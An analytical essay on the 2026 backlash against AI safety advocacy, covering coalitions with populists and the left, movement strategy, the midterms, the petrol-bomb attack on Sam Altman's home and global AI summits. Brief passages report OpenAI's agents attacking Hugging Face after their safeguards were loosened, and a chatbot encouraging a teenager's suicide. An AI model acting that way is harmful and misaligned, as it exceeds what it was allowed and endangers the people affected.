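Coxon's resignation brought the advocates their largest audience and their most intense criticism. The Defense Department posted that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". A few days after the resignation, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace and for outside evaluators inside AI companies. Much of the criticism then focused on who those evaluators would be.

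Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, tried to find out who was spreading it. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and to pick out dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack and counted them day by day. Four of the nine were:

- effective altruism is a "doomer cult"
- AI safety belongs to the "woke left"
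- METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, is not to be trusted
- existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary

All nine had long existed and rose sharply just after Coxon resigned. Johnston found that accounts tied to the White House, AI companies and their political groups did much of the posting, including Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Andreessen's venture capital firm.

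Johnston admits that some facts weaken the story of an industry campaign. Some of the heaviest posters, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams (who calls himself the Health Ranger), had no known industry ties, and a few people on the left joined in because they thought the fears were industry hype. Many well-funded groups were also trying to get warnings about AI in front of the public, so Johnston thinks some scepticism about them is fair.

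Johnston's method has weaknesses he says little about. He chose accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so his counts can't show what share of all critics have industry ties. The number of posts would also have risen that week if hundreds of people had reacted separately to the same news. He shows who was connected to whom, but those connections don't prove that anyone was told or paid to post. His publication, Model Republic, also belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog that works on AI safety, so he is a party to the dispute.

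The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* makes the same kind of case against the other side, with the same flaw. It starts from *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter in which about 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode helped organise it. The article traces their leaders and donors to effective altruism, and treats having an account on the movement's web forum as evidence of a tie. It also wrongly says that Jaan Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads. The letter disclosed the two non-profits' help, which is evidence against a secret campaign.

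RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) relays a more damaging claim, made by the outlet Pirate Wires, that the communications firm DEY. was working with Coxon himself. DEY. represents Yudkowsky and works with his institute. Pirate Wires had an email in which the firm tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September, the day after his post. He answered "Not at all" when Fox News asked him that same day whether he had worked with any third parties.

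The email is consistent with the firm having offered its help after the post had spread, and Coxon told the Washington Post that he had worked with no organisation before posting. His answer to Fox was broader, and if Pirate Wires' two anonymous sources are right, it was misleading. People judging whether Coxon is a reliable witness to life inside Anthropic can reasonably hold that answer against him, but it has no bearing on what a superintelligence would do.

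Other critics cared less about Coxon than about who would gain power. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares METR and its colleagues to the experts who advised social media companies on disinformation, whom it calls a censorship industry. It also mentions that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders. This is irrelevant to whether METR's tests are accurate, but it signals to conservative readers that METR is not on their side.

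Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* grants that most of the people it attacks are sincere, but accuses them of wanting to install a class of "permanent gatekeepers" drawn from their own friends. This is close to Richard Ngo's account of how outsiders react to people who gather power, whatever their motives. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* also argues that the cost of complying with safety rules would shut small companies out and leave OpenAI and Anthropic with a cartel. That would depend on the law. The RAISE Act, for example, exempts small developers, while requiring a licence for every model could have the effect Dossier fears.

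### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

On 15 September the Future of Life Institute held its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Nearly 300 people came. The speakers and guests included religious leaders, the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and parents whose children had killed themselves after talking to chatbots, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Bernie Sanders complained that the public had had "virtually no input into the AI revolution". He and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, were about to introduce a bill to ban superintelligence.

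Bannon spoke right after him. He said "We're not doomers," but he also opposed letting technology companies do as they liked. The coalition was broad by American standards, but Bannon, one of its two best-known speakers, wanted to expel all Chinese nationals, a large group of researchers, from America's AI laboratories. Sanders hoped that Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a pause.

The institute invited groups to the assembly that critics say AI safety leaves out, and they came. There is some reason to doubt that this shows inclusion works, because the populists already had their own reasons to restrain AI companies, and the institute gave them a larger audience. In the summer of 2025, well before the institute published its Pro-Human declaration in March 2026, Bannon and his allies fought a provision in Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. The Senate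 removed it by 99 votes to 1. Concern about child safety also led conservatives to support restraints. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after a chatbot encouraged him, testified to Congress that September.

Casar became convinced of the danger after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, according to Mowshowitz. Stan (2026) reported in *Hit the brakes* that Elizabeth Warren, a prominent Democratic senator, backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly.

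Support in Congress also crossed party lines that month. An observer quoted by Mowshowitz said that every senator at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents seemed to want both tougher liability for developers and new laws. The observer sided with the advocates and saw only a small part of the Senate. But if AI had already become a party issue, Republican senators would have had an easy opportunity to say so at the hearing.

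The House was less welcoming. Speaker Mike Johnson said he supported guardrails but that companies should police themselves, because a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. None of the usual explanations fits his objection very well, since someone who believes that AI is dangerous, and that China's AI would be more dangerous, can oppose a pause without feeling left out or taking anyone's money.

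### The left's dispute over extinction warnings

Many critics on the left see extinction warnings as advertising and call them "criti-hype", a word that Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology, coined in 2021 for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. The writer Richard Seymour makes this case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, but argues that their belief still helps the companies because it implies that a machine powerful enough to kill everyone deserves enormous investment, and that careless people will build it if careful people don't.

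Seymour also thinks the theory behind the warnings is confused. In his view, a language model has no more goals than a thermostat. Engineers train it to shrink the gap between its predictions and the right answers, and observers find it convenient to say the trained model wants something. He argues that it is a mistake to treat this description as a real cause that could produce further goals, such as staying switched on.

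He reads the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face in the same way. According to Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), he says the agents did what people had set them up to do, because OpenAI had connected the models to tools and loosened their safeguards to test them.

This warning about language is fair, but it weakens the advocates' argument less than Seymour supposes. A chess program doesn't want anything either, but it still takes its opponent's queen. If a system reliably acts as though it has an aim, it is a problem for people in its way whether or not it has an inner life. Engineers had loosened the safeguards, but that doesn't weaken the argument much either, because engineers will do so again.

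Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, answered Seymour's side in the same magazine a day later. He admits that the suspicion is reasonable after cryptocurrency, the metaverse, and earlier panics about overpopulation and particle accelerators. But he argues that past false alarms do not rule out a real danger or excuse anyone from checking the next one. He points out that some of those worried about AI do not sell it, including Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of risks to the banking system, and the British government's AI Security Institute.

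His witnesses support a smaller claim than Coxon's. Bailey is worried about banks, and one can agree with him without thinking that humanity will end. Phillips accepts this, arguing that advanced AI could be far more dangerous than the sceptics allow even if extinction is unlikely.

Mowshowitz objects more directly to the idea that talk of extinction is a sales pitch. He writes that companies discourage their current employees from talking about extinction, and that the most worried ones keep resigning so that they can speak. A company that profited from such talk would presumably encourage it. This is good evidence against a deliberate marketing plan, but it doesn't refute Seymour's view that sincere warnings happen to help the companies raise money. Sceptics can add that Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI, though those shares would probably lose value if Congress did what he asks.

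Sacks has also accused Anthropic of fear-mongering as a strategy of "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* sets his charge beside Seymour's. Both men reject the warnings, but Sacks wants the government to stay out of the way, while Seymour complains that unfounded threats draw regulation away from low wages, data centres and fraud. The Nation's own example of a harm that deserves attention is Lavender, a system that, according to the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, drew up lists of people for Israel's army to kill in Gaza. Better alignment would not have saved anyone in that case, because Lavender did what its users wanted.

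The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* raises the concern that the more people discuss what AI might decide to do, the less they ask what its makers are choosing to do. But it also describes serious talk of regulation among more lawmakers as welcome. Such left-wing critics object more to safety advocates' reasons than to the laws advocates propose, and they might support a bill that covered harms from both AI's decisions and its makers' choices.

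### Which explanation fits whom

Exclusion explains the opposition of Leading the Future's donors less well than that of any other group. They run or finance AI companies and have friends in the White House, so nobody has shut them out of decisions about AI. Money is the better explanation, since safety rules would cost them more than almost anyone else. Their optimism about AI may still be sincere, but it matches their financial interests, so it is hard to know which one motivates them. Observers can distinguish the two only when they conflict, as when an employee gives up shares in order to speak.

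The Trump administration opposes AI safety measures for several reasons. Trump doesn't believe in the danger and calls it a hoax. His officials also say that the United States must beat China, and they took advice from Sacks, an investor. The attacks on effective altruism look like an attempt to make this opposition a party cause. That attempt had not won over Republican voters by September 2026, if Shor is right that majorities of them wanted the government to act immediately.

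Disbelief in AI's capabilities best explains the left's lack of support for safety measures. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes several left-wing publications that describe language models as machines for guessing the next word. The novelist Cory Doctorow calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". Including people who hold this view in AI safety advocacy would not make them fear superintelligence.

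People on the left who have changed their minds about AI seem to have done so because of events. In *The AI Emergency Is Already Here*, published by Common Dreams, a lifelong campaigner against war and racism says he considered AI a secondary issue until the Hugging Face attack made the danger concrete. He now wants unions and civil rights groups to make democratic control of AI a central demand. He doesn't mention being invited by AI safety advocates.

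Some on the left also complain of exclusion. The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote a paper that the 2023 pause letter cited, objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* takes up her point that broadcasters treat industry insiders as authorities, whether they praise AI or fear it, and label everyone else sceptics. A fairer choice of guests would answer that complaint, but Bender would presumably use the airtime to say that the danger is imaginary.

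People with the least say over AI are often furious about it, and they direct their anger mostly at the companies. In *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, 2026), Jasmine Sun describes people who see AI as a project that billionaires are forcing on them. In April 2026, an Indiana councilman who had approved a data centre woke to 13 gunshots and a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". The same week, a 20-year-old threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home. He had joined an online group that campaigns for a pause and had written about existential risk. Most of the people Sun describes will never do anything violent, but she thinks they feel powerless and will resist by whatever means they have. Exclusion may well explain their anger, and that anger makes them possible allies of AI safety advocates.

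Exclusion is most convincing as an explanation for opposition from conservative critics such as Dossier and the Foundation for Freedom Online. Partisanship explains their tone, but they also have a specific grievance. Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, and most of them would come from a field with hardly any conservatives. A government could test how much this matters by letting both parties appoint the evaluators and keeping the rest of the plan unchanged. If exclusion is the cause, these critics should soften their opposition, while donors to Leading the Future should keep spending because they would face the same costs as before.

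## Whether advocates should take up other groups' concerns

Many people who are angry at AI companies could become allies of AI safety advocates, but few of them are angry about extinction. They worry about losing their jobs, what chatbots do to their children, surveillance, or a data centre planned near their homes. Advocates have to decide whether to campaign on these subjects too or keep to catastrophic risk.

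A combined campaign would be hard to hold together. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* points out that people hostile to the industry disagree about what the threat is and what to do about it.

### The case for a broad movement

In March 2026, protesters met outside Anthropic's San Francisco office to demand an end to the AI race. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the crowd at a few dozen to a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Small crowds don't prove that the public is indifferent, since, as *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* notes, ChatGPT came out less than four years ago.

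Alex McCoy, who builds alliances with the left for the campaign group Humans First, thinks the threat of extinction will never bring crowds out to protest. He told Transformer that organisers put the people who suffer most at the centre of their campaigns because those people fight the hardest. The article's examples are graduates who can't find work, women humiliated by fake sexual images, and content moderators in Nairobi who look at traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour. McCoy also argues that Congress will pass some law on AI whatever happens, and that the organised groups who turn up will shape it. The companies will always have more money than the advocates, who therefore need the support of voters and workers.

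McCoy is right that people who have already been harmed have a strong motive to fight, but they often lack the means. A moderator in Nairobi has no vote in American elections and little time to organise. Akshyae Singh, who trains video makers to explain AI risk, complains that people in AI safety rarely try anything without firm proof that it will work. His side has no such proof either, because nobody has yet shown that a more varied movement would pass more laws.

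*I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026), a LessWrong post, makes a more combative version of this argument. The writer ran Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York and now advises Guardrails Alliance, a political group that campaigns for AI regulation. The post argues that any rule strong enough to lower the risk of extinction will also cut AI companies' profits, so all of them, including Anthropic, will resist it. The writer expects the fight to last for decades as the technology changes, and wants advocates to copy the message and methods of unions and the populist left because they have long experience of such fights.

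The post also claims that laws against other harms, such as chatbots in schools, would help because they too reduce profits. That is less convincing, because a company could lose all its school customers and still train its largest model on schedule.

Kate Gage, who runs the Higher Ground Institute, calls people with this outlook "AI populists". She says in *The AI Factions* that they treat harms such as deepfakes and job losses both as real problems and as a way to recruit people for larger demands about wealth and power. Some voters are already worried about AI. A congressional candidate writes in The New Republic's *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta* of planning not to mention AI for the first few months of the campaign, but voters raised it at every event in the first week. Most asked about children, scams or work, but a 73-year-old watermelon grower said that "rogue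 bots" might kill everyone.

### The case against

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, says he thinks a popular movement would do more harm than good. His first reason is that good safety policy keeps changing. A pause at the level of GPT-4, for example, would be unworkable now. Experts can drop an outdated demand, but people who have marched for it may feel betrayed. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall.

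A reader replied that movements change their demands more easily than Leicht thinks. The coalition that took Britain out of the European Union later reassembled around migration and blamed elites for thwarting Brexit. The reader added that movements that grow this way rarely produce good policy, which supports Leicht's conclusion for a different reason.

Leicht also expects more popular causes to take over the movement. Suppose advocates, a parents' group and a union back a bill that requires outside tests of dangerous models, limits on chatbots for children, and notice before AI layoffs. The companies offer to accept everything except the tests. That gives the parents' group and the union what they wanted, and the advocates can't hold out alone. The partners could agree in advance to refuse any partial deal, but then the advocates would have to reject a good law on testing if it did nothing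 for the union.

Something like this may have happened in 2026. Leicht's *The Flood* describes a draft federal law that offered real safety gains but would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading safety advocacy group, ran advertisements against Trahan, a member of Congress, over the draft. The advertisements linked the override to murders and school shootings and left out the draft's safety merits. Leicht concedes that the state laws are strong and that a better deal might come along, so the group could have had sound safety reasons to oppose the draft. The group is also a professional policy organisation, which suggests that an organisation can drift from its central aim without a mass movement pushing it.

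His other fear is that movement-building will discredit support that already exists. He argues that the Senate refused to block state AI laws in 2025 because senators believed the public anger was spontaneous. If donors had organised it, the other side could have dismissed it as "astroturf", a fake grassroots campaign. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a partisan attack, has since made that accusation against Humans First, calling it a vehicle of the effective altruist left that used Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck as cover. Beck and Bannon are hardly under anyone's control, but a senator could use the charge as an excuse to ignore their followers.

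Experts may also lose credibility if the public confuses them with reckless campaigners. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former video producer, as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the technology down. Leicht cites research on environmental protest that found radicals can help moderates, but only while people see the two as clearly distinct. That distinction is hard to maintain when both groups depend on the same donors.

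Sherman was furious with Leicht's essay and asked who had given a small group in San Francisco the right to decide who may talk about a danger to his children. Leicht answered that anyone may take part, and that he objects only to donors and strategists deliberately building a movement. He prefers separate groups with narrow causes, such as artists who campaign on copyright. He holds up Encode as an example to follow because it combined its youth advocacy with laws against child sexual abuse material.

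Leicht and McCoy both want parents, artists and workers involved. They disagree mainly about who should organise them and whether the campaign should use the name "AI safety". Leicht's version is also open to the charge of astroturfing, since the Stanford Review has already traced Encode's leaders and donors to effective altruism.

### Which causes cost support

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that every opinion an advocate voices on an unrelated issue drives away people who might have accepted the warning about AI. It gives the example of an astronomer who finds an asteroid that may hit the Earth in 2035. She warns Congress, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform, and people start to wonder how real the asteroid is. The essay separates the politics a cause can't avoid, such as treaties and limits on computing power, from "hobby politics", such as a safety researcher's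 opinions on immigration or the Middle East.

Its main example is climate change. Industries that stood to lose money spent decades presenting climate action as a left-wing cause, and activists helped them by also taking up left-wing causes. Sceptical Republicans concluded that climate action was part of a package they disliked. A reader objected that this partisan split isn't inevitable, because nearly half the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, favour climate action.

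The essay is often relevant to how researchers behave online, but it doesn't settle whether they should campaign on jobs or children. AI affects both, so a parent who hears an AI expert discuss chatbots won't think the expert has changed the subject. And not every additional cause repels half the country, since residents of both parties oppose data centres.

A movement can also have a mass following and a single cause. The Anti-Saloon League, founded in Ohio in 1893, organised through Protestant churches and judged politicians of both parties only by how they voted on alcohol. Its method won a constitutional ban in 1919 but did not keep the public in favour of it, and the United States repealed the ban in 1933.

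Advocates could choose causes by asking whether the remedy would also make a catastrophe less likely. The laws in this table are invented examples.

| Concern | Possible law | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Developers pay for harm their chatbots cause | Could lower it, if they are also liable for other dangerous behaviour |
| Jobs | Companies retrain the workers they replace | Very little |
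| Surveillance | Police need a warrant to use facial recognition | Very little |
| Data centres | No new construction | Could lower it by slowing training, unless companies build abroad |

Advocates can campaign for liability without neglecting their own aim. They might also support retraining because it is fair, or because a union will support testing in return, but they shouldn't claim that retraining protects anyone from extinction.

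### The midterm elections

The elections of November 2026 gave both sides some evidence. According to Gage's post-election edition, the AI populist groups Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance tried to defeat six and five candidates respectively, and all of them lost. Gage counts eleven defeats, but Jon Husted of Ohio is on both lists, so ten people lost.

Nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from the party, and Gage herself warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. The wave can't explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, who was a Democrat, but one race is too few to prove that the populist message works.

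The same problem affects the results of Public First, the Anthropic-funded network that supported candidates in both parties. Of the candidates Gage names, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. Most of these Republicans might have lost with any message on AI, so their losses may not show that the attempt to work with conservatives failed.

Voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Residents tend to force such votes where they are already angry, so the results overstate how unpopular data centres are nationally. But they show that a local grievance can win elections in places where few people have heard of alignment.

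The spending figures don't fit McCoy's argument well, because the advocates were not short of money in this contest. Groups that favour regulation spent $44.4 million on the elections through political committees, while the industry's side spent $27.9 million and still had more than $20 million left. But Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm, and the Mamdani campaign's former manager thinks advocates can't rely on Anthropic once a law threatens its profits. If that is right, they will need supporters whose money doesn't come from AI.

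### Two appeals to conservatives

Hardly any alignment researchers are conservative, so some advocates have tried to make their case to conservatives directly. AE Studio described its attempt in *Making a conservative case for alignment*, published around the time of Trump's 2024 election victory. Over several months, its staff had met members of the House task force on AI, senior congressional staff and think-tank researchers.

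The company presented alignment as a way to conserve civilisation and keep America ahead of China, and said it needn't slow progress. It began by explaining how little anyone understands about what happens inside a model, then gave security failures at the laboratories as concrete examples of the danger. The company reported that once listeners had absorbed this, they proposed measures of their own, such as more money for the government's AI Safety Institute. It concluded that the field needed genuine conservatives to do this work, not people who were "kinda pretending to be".

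AE Studio named none of these people and didn't say how many changed their minds. It also acknowledged that it was asking them for public money for the kind of research it does. AE Studio wrote that Trump was likely to be sympathetic because he had described very powerful AI as frightening, but by September 2026 he was calling the warnings a hoax. Interest shown in a private meeting may be real and still have no effect on what an administration does.

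Geoffrey Miller, himself a conservative, made a very different appeal in his September 2025 speech to the National Conservatism Conference, which he published as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025). About 1,200 people had registered for the event. Miller had found many listeners oddly unconcerned about extinction, so he argued that superintelligence would also ruin education, work, marriage and religion.

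He put each in terms his audience already used. He said AI tutors would teach children the secular values of the Bay Area, and that AI systems would resemble immigrants who take jobs, multiply quickly and never assimilate. He called for a worldwide halt and said people should treat those who build superintelligence as traitors to the nation and their species.

On LessWrong, Kaj Sotala said he had expected to like Miller's speech but thought it demonised much of the AI safety community. Miller had listed rationalists among the people who want AI to replace God. Sotala thought anyone persuaded by this would stop listening to the researchers who know most about the danger. Miller replied that stigma is the main power the public has over the industry, and that technical safety work often serves as cover for companies that keep racing.

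Stigma may deter some people from joining an AI company, but Sotala's objection is strong if outside experts are to test models, because the public would have to trust those experts. Miller thought the speech was a success and mentioned good questions and an interview with Bannon's *War Room*. As with AE Studio, the only assessment of how well it went is the speaker's own.

AE Studio told conservatives that America should win the AI race by solving alignment first, while Miller told them that an American superintelligence would ruin America. Neither position is obviously the conservative one. Miller's comparison with immigrants would also offend many of the union members and progressives whom McCoy hopes to recruit, and they can read the speech online.

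Advocates have also courted the left. Yudkowsky and Soares met Bernie Sanders in Berkeley in February 2026, after years of treating mass persuasion as a distraction. Readers of *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* disagreed about whether courting the left was wise. One thought that advocates' distaste for the left had made them trust business too much, so that many joined the companies they feared. The author replied that disbelief in AI's abilities is widespread on the left.

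### Translating an argument or sharing control

AE Studio and Miller both knew what they wanted before they met their audience, and they adapted their arguments to suit it. There is nothing wrong with this if the arguments stay true, but it gives the audience no influence over the aims.

Translation can reach many people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British safety group, had drawn just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video that the group paid a popular creator to make with it drew 1.6 million. But watching a video gives people no more say in what ControlAI campaigns for.

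Sharing control means letting new allies change what the campaign demands. Guardrails Alliance comes closer to this because it takes money from the American Federation of Teachers and an association of university professors, which can withdraw their funding if they dislike its direction. Groups with their own members can also make credible threats to politicians. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that Guardrails Action had promised "active, mobilized opposition" to candidates who wouldn't commit to safety rules.

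Allies with real influence may also disagree with one another. Residents may want to stop a data centre that construction workers want to build, and Phillips warns the left not to treat such workers as class traitors. Advocates who take up the residents' cause risk losing the workers' support, and someone has to decide whose concerns matter more. If the advocates always decide, their allies don't have real influence.

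Advocates can share control over some issues and not others. For example, they could let a union decide what to demand on layoffs while keeping their own position on dangerous models, as long as they tell the union this at the start. By Montanaro's test, they would then have some claim to represent the union's members on layoffs, where the members can contradict them, but no new claim to represent the members on extinction.

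### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. He was carrying a document about "our impending extinction", according to the federal complaint quoted in KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). California charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, and federal prosecutors added firearm and explosives charges.

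On 8 July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, where a court decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). New details about his mental health emerged the same day. The California charges were still unproven, and no court had established a motive.

Transformer suggested within weeks that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear into political action. On this view, organising gives angry people an alternative to violence.

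This case fits the theory poorly. The accused had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that organises peaceful protests and condemned the attack. He had found a peaceful outlet, and if the charges are true, it didn't stop him. Fox 11's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* dates his activity there to two years earlier and says it is unclear why he went from talk to violence. His document was also about extinction, so a campaign about jobs or data centres would not obviously have answered his fears. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes an earlier scare that raises the same doubt, in which OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat attributed to a senior member of the protest group Stop AI.

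Strangers' reactions to the attack were better evidence for the theory. People on Reddit and Instagram joked about it and offered to pay the suspect's bail, some under their full names. This suggests that hostility to AI executives extends well beyond people who fear superintelligence. But a joke on Instagram is weak evidence that its author would hurt anyone or go to a march.

Opponents of the advocates can't prove much from the attack either. Decades of climate warnings haven't led to many attacks on oil executives, as Transformer points out, and they should have if warnings of extinction reliably made people violent. The charges, if proved, would show that someone who believed the warnings could turn to violence, which is reason enough for advocates to condemn violence and choose their words carefully. To find out whether a broad movement makes such attacks rarer, researchers would have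 to compare many causes over many years, including some whose supporters had plenty of peaceful groups to join.

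## Which countries and organisations have a seat in AI governance

Campaigners can decide how much control to share with unions, parents or churches, but governments and companies decide who gets a seat when they negotiate over AI. Some seats carry more influence than others. A content moderator from Nairobi might attend a summit but only listen to speeches. She might give a speech and later find her complaint in the official summary but the agreement unchanged. Or she might belong to a union whose signature the others need, so they would have to change the agreement to get it.

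Different evidence shows whether a group was invited, heard or able to change the outcome. Attendance lists show who was invited. If a group's concern appears in the agenda or the final text, that is evidence that the organisers heard it. Its power over the outcome becomes clear only when it objects, because the others then either give way or carry on without it.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

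Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced models. The signatories included China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International and the main trade union federations of Britain and the United States, published an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They wrote that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI in favour of a few large technology companies. The dangers they considered urgent were already happening, such as algorithms firing workers or banks refusing people loans because of their postcode.

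The government's guest list only partly supports the complaint. It included the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, both known for their work on present harms, as well as the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. But it included no trade unions, so the complaint is stronger when it comes to workers.

Some of the countries on the list had little influence either. On the second day Sunak met a smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and leading AI companies, who agreed that governments should help test new models before release. China and Kenya had signed the declaration but took no part in this agreement, the summit's most practical result.

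Three more summits followed.

| Summit | Who took part | Theme | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU signed | Safety of the most advanced models | A declaration, and a smaller agreement on testing |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 16 companies made safety commitments |
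| Paris, February 2025 | People from more than 100 countries | Action | About 60 countries signed a statement, but the United States and Britain refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration | Impact | Voluntary initiatives |

Safety became less prominent as attendance grew. This gives only weak support to AI safety advocates who might conclude that inviting more participants draws attention away from safety, because the theme had already widened in Seoul, where the same ten countries that had agreed on testing at Bletchley issued the leaders' declaration.

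The host chooses the theme and the guests, so one decision can explain both changes. France wanted to attract business, and President Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of investment in AI. A new American administration had taken office three weeks earlier, and Vice President JD Vance said in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days of the summit, and none of these three governments was making a concession to poorer countries.

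Wider attendance may still have pushed in the same direction. Before a United Nations meeting on AI in July 2026, the organisers asked governments and others for their priorities. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to get the skills, computing power and institutions they need. Most other groups put safety first. Adding governments to a summit may therefore reduce discussion of safety, and adding charities and researchers may increase it, though the groups may not all mean the same thing by "safety".

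Critics still considered the summits unfair after more guests were included. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, noted complaints about how the organisers of the first three summits chose participants, and about the limited mix of rich and poor countries. As host in 2026, India gained the power to set the agenda, which no guest had, and could make development the subject of a summit, though it could not make any company develop its models differently.

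### What critics from the Global Majority want

Liz Orembo works for Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), she argues that a place at existing meetings would not be enough. She distinguishes model risks, such as a system's ability to help with a biological weapon, from deployment risks, which depend on where and how people use the system.

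Her most striking example comes from the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which described machines that translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A model could pass every test for deception and weapons and still make this mistake in a clinic if nobody had tested it in the patient's language. She also mentions credit-scoring systems that exclude informal workers, digital identity programmes that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse, and automated welfare decisions with no right of appeal.

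Orembo also argues that many safety proposals take working institutions for granted. Suppose a lender discloses that its software often misjudges people without payslips. In a country with a strong data protection authority, a newspaper might report the disclosure and the authority might act on it. The same disclosure may change nothing in a country that has no such authority and where most people work informally. A transparency rule could therefore do very little in a country with weak courts, even if the company obeys it fully.

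She calls the harms of ordinary systems "existential" for the people who suffer them, which stretches the word's usual meaning. She doesn't need the word to make her argument, since a mistake that kills patients is a safety problem by any normal standard. She also accepts that the dangers of the most advanced models are real and deserve attention.

The Brookings series that Okolo introduced also criticises benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Several widely used benchmarks are in English and draw on American law, politics and history. Okolo suggests adding the West African school-leaving examination, Brazil's national secondary school examination and Thailand's medical licensing test. These would show whether a model is useful in more places, but they measure knowledge more than safety. A model that passed the Thai medical examination might still give dangerous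 advice in Lao. Tests for particular mistakes in particular languages would therefore address Orembo's concern better than a wider choice of examinations.

The series covered Africa, Southeast Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania, whose positions differ greatly. Okolo notes that the United Arab Emirates has invested $500 million in AI, whereas Brunei, Laos, East Timor and Myanmar remain outside discussions about governing it. When she wrote, no country in the non-Latin Caribbean had published a national AI strategy. "Global Majority" is useful shorthand for people whom the main negotiations often miss, but it covers countries so different that an Emirati minister is no better placed than a Danish one to know what Laotian farmers want.

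### The network of safety institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models, often before release. The institutes usually depend on voluntary agreements with the companies for access. Their international network began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 its members dropped "safety" from the name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

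Kenya was the network's only African founder, and no founder came from Latin America. India set up its own institute in January 2025. In July 2026, Orembo still described Kenya as a participant and wrote that very few countries from the Global South take part. She argues that countries outside the network lose the chance to shape what the institutes test and to examine foreign systems before their own citizens use them.

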